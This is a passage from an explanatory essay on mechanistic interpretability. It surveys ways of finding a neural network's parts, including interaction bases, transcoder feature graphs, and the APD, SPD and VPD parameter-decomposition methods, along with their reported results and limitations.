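Such a rotation leaves the network's output unchanged only where no nonlinear function acts on the units one by one, as in a transformer's residual stream. ReLU units can be reordered or rescaled, but generally not rotated, so their axes are less arbitrary. Units can still be the wrong parts even when a nonlinear function acts on each one. In Saha and colleagues' tanh networks, directions separated the tasks far better than units did.

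*The Local Interaction Basis* (2024) introduced a way to choose axes from the network's own computation:

1. Record the activations in each layer, subtract their averages, and discard directions in which they hardly vary.
2. Working backwards from the last layer, use derivatives to measure how strongly each direction affects the next layer.
3. Make the directions with the most distinct effects the new axes, using the eigenvectors of these measurements.

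The result is a graph of directions, which an analyst can cluster the same way as a graph of units. In the rotated network, clustering would recover the two chains if x1 and x2 varied independently and by different amounts. If they varied equally, the eigenvectors would be arbitrary and clustering could miss the chains.

In networks trained on modular addition and CIFAR-10, the new axes interacted more sparsely than principal components, which are the directions of greatest variation. In language models, the new axes did not substantially improve sparsity or interpretability. Superposition may be part of the reason, because changing the axes cannot produce more directions than there are units. The example above needs three directions, but two hidden units give at most two.

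### Graphs of learned features

Sparse autoencoders remove this limit by learning more features than the layer has units. So do transcoders, which predict a layer's output from its input. An analyst can then treat the features as nodes, measure how strongly each affects later ones, and cluster the resulting graph. In the three-feature example, three nodes would replace the two hidden units, and they could go in separate groups.

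However, the number of nodes depends on the size of the dictionary, the list of features the method can use. With a larger dictionary, a transcoder can replace one broad feature with several narrow ones, each active on fewer inputs. In the extreme, it could give every training example its own feature. Bushnaq and colleagues compared dictionaries of about 4,000 and 32,000 features in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* and confirmed that the larger ones split existing features rather than adding new ones.

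The fragments of a split feature are active on different inputs, so clustering by activity would tend to separate them, while clustering by connections might group them together. An analyst who found several groups would have to check whether they were separate functions or fragments of one.

A transcoder also has a different architecture from the layer it replaces and can represent computations that the layer could not. Like a retrained pruned network, it may therefore produce the right outputs through a different computation. Any module found in its graph still needs a causal test in the original model.

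### Dividing the weights

Parameter decomposition keeps the original network and looks for its parts in the weights. It differs from a mask over individual weights because it can divide one weight among several parts. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, introduced the first such method discussed here, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD). It treats all the network's weights as one long vector and looks for smaller vectors that meet three conditions:

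- **Faithfulness:** the parts add up to the original weights.
- **Minimality:** only a few parts are enough to reproduce the output on any given input.
- **Simplicity:** each part involves few layers and few directions within them.

In the three-feature network, the weights for each feature meet all three conditions. By contrast, singular value decomposition, a standard way to break up a matrix, can give at most two parts because the matrix has only two rows.

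On each batch of inputs, APD uses gradients to estimate how much each part matters. It keeps the most important parts, adds them together, and runs the network with only those weights. Training then adjusts the parts so that the outputs match the original network's and the other two conditions are met.

Braun and colleagues tested APD on networks that stored 5 features in 2 units and 40 features in 10. The learned parts pointed in almost exactly the same directions as the true ones, with average cosine similarities of 0.998 and 0.996, but they were too short, at about 89% and 94% of the correct length.

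A harder test used 50 neurons to compute 100 functions of the form x + ReLU(x). Each function used several neurons, which it shared with other functions. APD found a part for each function, even in a version that spread the neurons over two layers. Removing half of the parts barely changed the output if the relevant part remained. However, some parts also computed a little of a second function.

In APD, every part is as large as the whole network, and the user has to choose in advance how many parts should be active on average. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) addressed both problems. Its method, SPD, divides each weight matrix into rank-one pieces, each of which reads from one direction and writes to another. A piece takes much less memory than a copy of the network, and there can be more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns.

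SPD also learns to predict each piece's causal importance g, a number from 0 to 1, for each input. During training, it multiplies the piece by

m = g + (1 − g)r,

where r is a random number between 0 and 1. A piece with g = 1 stays intact, while a piece with g = 0 can be anywhere between intact and absent. The output should stay the same in either case, and a penalty pushes every g towards zero. The method therefore has to find pieces that it can weaken in many combinations without affecting the answer.

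On the feature-storage models, SPD recovered the directions almost perfectly, with lengths within about 3% of the correct values. It also decomposed a version with an extra identity matrix in the middle, where APD failed. The largest network that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed with SPD had 51 neurons across three layers and computed 102 functions. The results for the multi-layer networks still depended on the random seed.

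APD and SPD disagreed about the matrix that carries the neurons' outputs in the 100-function network. APD divided it into 100 parts, one for each function, while SPD found 50 pieces that were active together and so amounted to a single part. The researchers had not been sure which answer to expect. They judged SPD's to be right, partly because it reproduced the original computation more cleanly, but they had no independently known answer to check it against.

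### Decomposing a language model

*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) describes a related approach that looks for parts by reconstructing gradients instead of weights. In 2026, Bushnaq and colleagues extended the SPD line of work to a complete small language model, decomposing the attention and feedforward matrices of a four-layer model with 67 million parameters. The result had 9,972 pieces in use, of which an average of 205 mattered at each token.

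Their new method, VPD, adds an adversary to the random masks. The adversary searches for the most damaging combination of removals among the pieces that the decomposition treats as unimportant. This catches cases like the earlier cancellation example, where removing both of x3's connections is harmless but removing only one is not. VPD should therefore count both as important.

Attention heads were the wrong parts for some of this model's computations. One query piece and one key piece worked together across several heads to direct attention to recent tokens. Removing the query piece greatly reduced that attention, while removing most other query pieces had very little effect.

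The adversary also changed the size of the circuits. After "The princess lost", the full model gave "her" a probability of 0.586. The researchers looked for the pieces behind this prediction twice, first with an ordinary learned mask, then with random and adversarial removals added. The table shows the probability of "her" under three ways of treating the other pieces.

| Pieces kept | Others removed | Others weakened at random | Others weakened by the adversary |
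|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.895 | 0.969 | below 0.0005 |
| 150 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |

When everything else is removed, the six-piece circuit predicts the right pronoun even more confidently than the full model does. But it omits pieces that suppress competing predictions, so the prediction can fail when some of the other pieces remain. Bushnaq and colleagues expect the same problem wherever researchers select a subnetwork with a learned mask and no adversary.

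The larger circuit may not be the correct one either. An adversary can combine small, accidental effects that never occur together in ordinary use, so requiring complete robustness could make irrelevant pieces look necessary. The decomposition as a whole is also far from robust. Its divergence from the original model's predictions was 0.83 after 20 steps of adversarial search and 40.2 after 320.

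The decomposed model loses some performance even without an adversary. With random masks, it predicted text about as well as the original had after 27% of its training. With only the pieces judged important, it did about as well as the original had after 8% to 12%, depending on the cutoff. The pieces therefore account for much of what the model does, but leave out some of what it learned later in training.

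### Choices that still shape the modules

Parameter decomposition still prunes and clusters, but it does both to learned pieces of the weights. It uses importance values to remove pieces separately for each input, and an analyst then groups the pieces that belong together. In the SPD experiments, the researchers grouped the pieces by hand because they knew the correct grouping or could easily see it. In the VPD study, Bushnaq and colleagues added an automatic method that looks for the shortest description of which pieces are active together.

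One of the resulting groups contained a piece from the second attention layer and two from the third, all of which respond to opening angle brackets, so a group can span layers, as a sub-function might. But the researchers rarely used the clustering, because individual pieces were fairly easy to interpret, and they did not carefully tune the setting that controls how many groups it forms. The method also compares pieces only at the same token, so it could miss a circuit whose steps happen at different tokens.

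The similarity measure used for grouping matters here too. In the informal write-up *Functioning coactivation, not Fisher, recovers published residual-MLP mechanisms*, Mayner kept the decomposition fixed and varied only this measure. Grouping pieces that were active together recovered the known mechanisms better than using a measure based on the outputs' gradients, which he had predicted would work best.

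The strength of the sparsity penalty can also change which parts SPD finds. In the 100-function network, several pieces responded to the same input when the penalty was too weak, and the single output part split into roughly one piece per function when it was too strong. The strong penalty also made the outputs less accurate, which can help an analyst notice the problem. In a language model, every setting loses some accuracy, so it may be harder to tell which number of parts is right.

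VPD seems to avoid the kind of splitting that affects transcoders. Fragments of one mechanism would interfere with one another when random masks left several on. Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number of available pieces from half to four times the original, and the number VPD used hardly changed. This is good evidence that dictionary size doesn't determine the result, but the experiment did not vary the penalties.

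A different problem arises when two mechanisms are active on nearly every input, because sparsity then gives little reason to separate them. A contributor to the online discussion of Bushnaq and colleagues' work was unsure whether the method could separate such mechanisms in practice, though in theory it should. Even if it does, grouping the pieces by activity can merge them again. This is a serious limitation when looking for a compositional algorithm. For example, a network that always computes a + b and then squares the result uses both steps on every input, so they would look like one component. To separate them, the analyst would need to consider how the pieces connect, or use interchange interventions on the intermediate value.

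Redundancy causes the opposite problem, because it can make a part disappear. If either of two mechanisms is enough to support a prediction, the penalty favours keeping one and marking the other as unnecessary. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026) built a toy model with redundant mechanisms, and the decomposition missed many of them. The missed mechanisms remained in the leftover weights, which are added to the pieces to recover the original network. A decomposition for CSS, a language for styling web pages, showed preliminary signs of the same failure, but one for two Python libraries did not. An analyst should therefore check the leftover weights for mechanisms before concluding that the list of parts is complete.

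### Networks in which units may be enough

The case against treating single units as parts is weaker for networks trained to be sparse. In Gao and colleagues' weight-sparse transformers, for example, single units were adequate parts for at least the bracket task.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* went beyond selected tasks by using a language model to write a short description of when each weight mattered, then testing the description on new text. Only 12% to 31% of the weights had a single description that passed, though this was a higher share than in dense models. The result concerns weights rather than units, and a unit whose incoming weights each have one clear use could still combine several features.

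Units are also more plausible parts in the small Boolean networks, where features are active together too often for superposition to work well. But a hidden layer can still represent features along directions that don't line up with single units, and a network can mix sub-functions for other reasons. An analyst could check for this by decomposing the weights of a pruned Boolean network without using its unit clusters. If the resulting parts used the same units as the clusters and passed the same interchange interventions, the analyst would have a good reason to keep the simpler description in terms of units.
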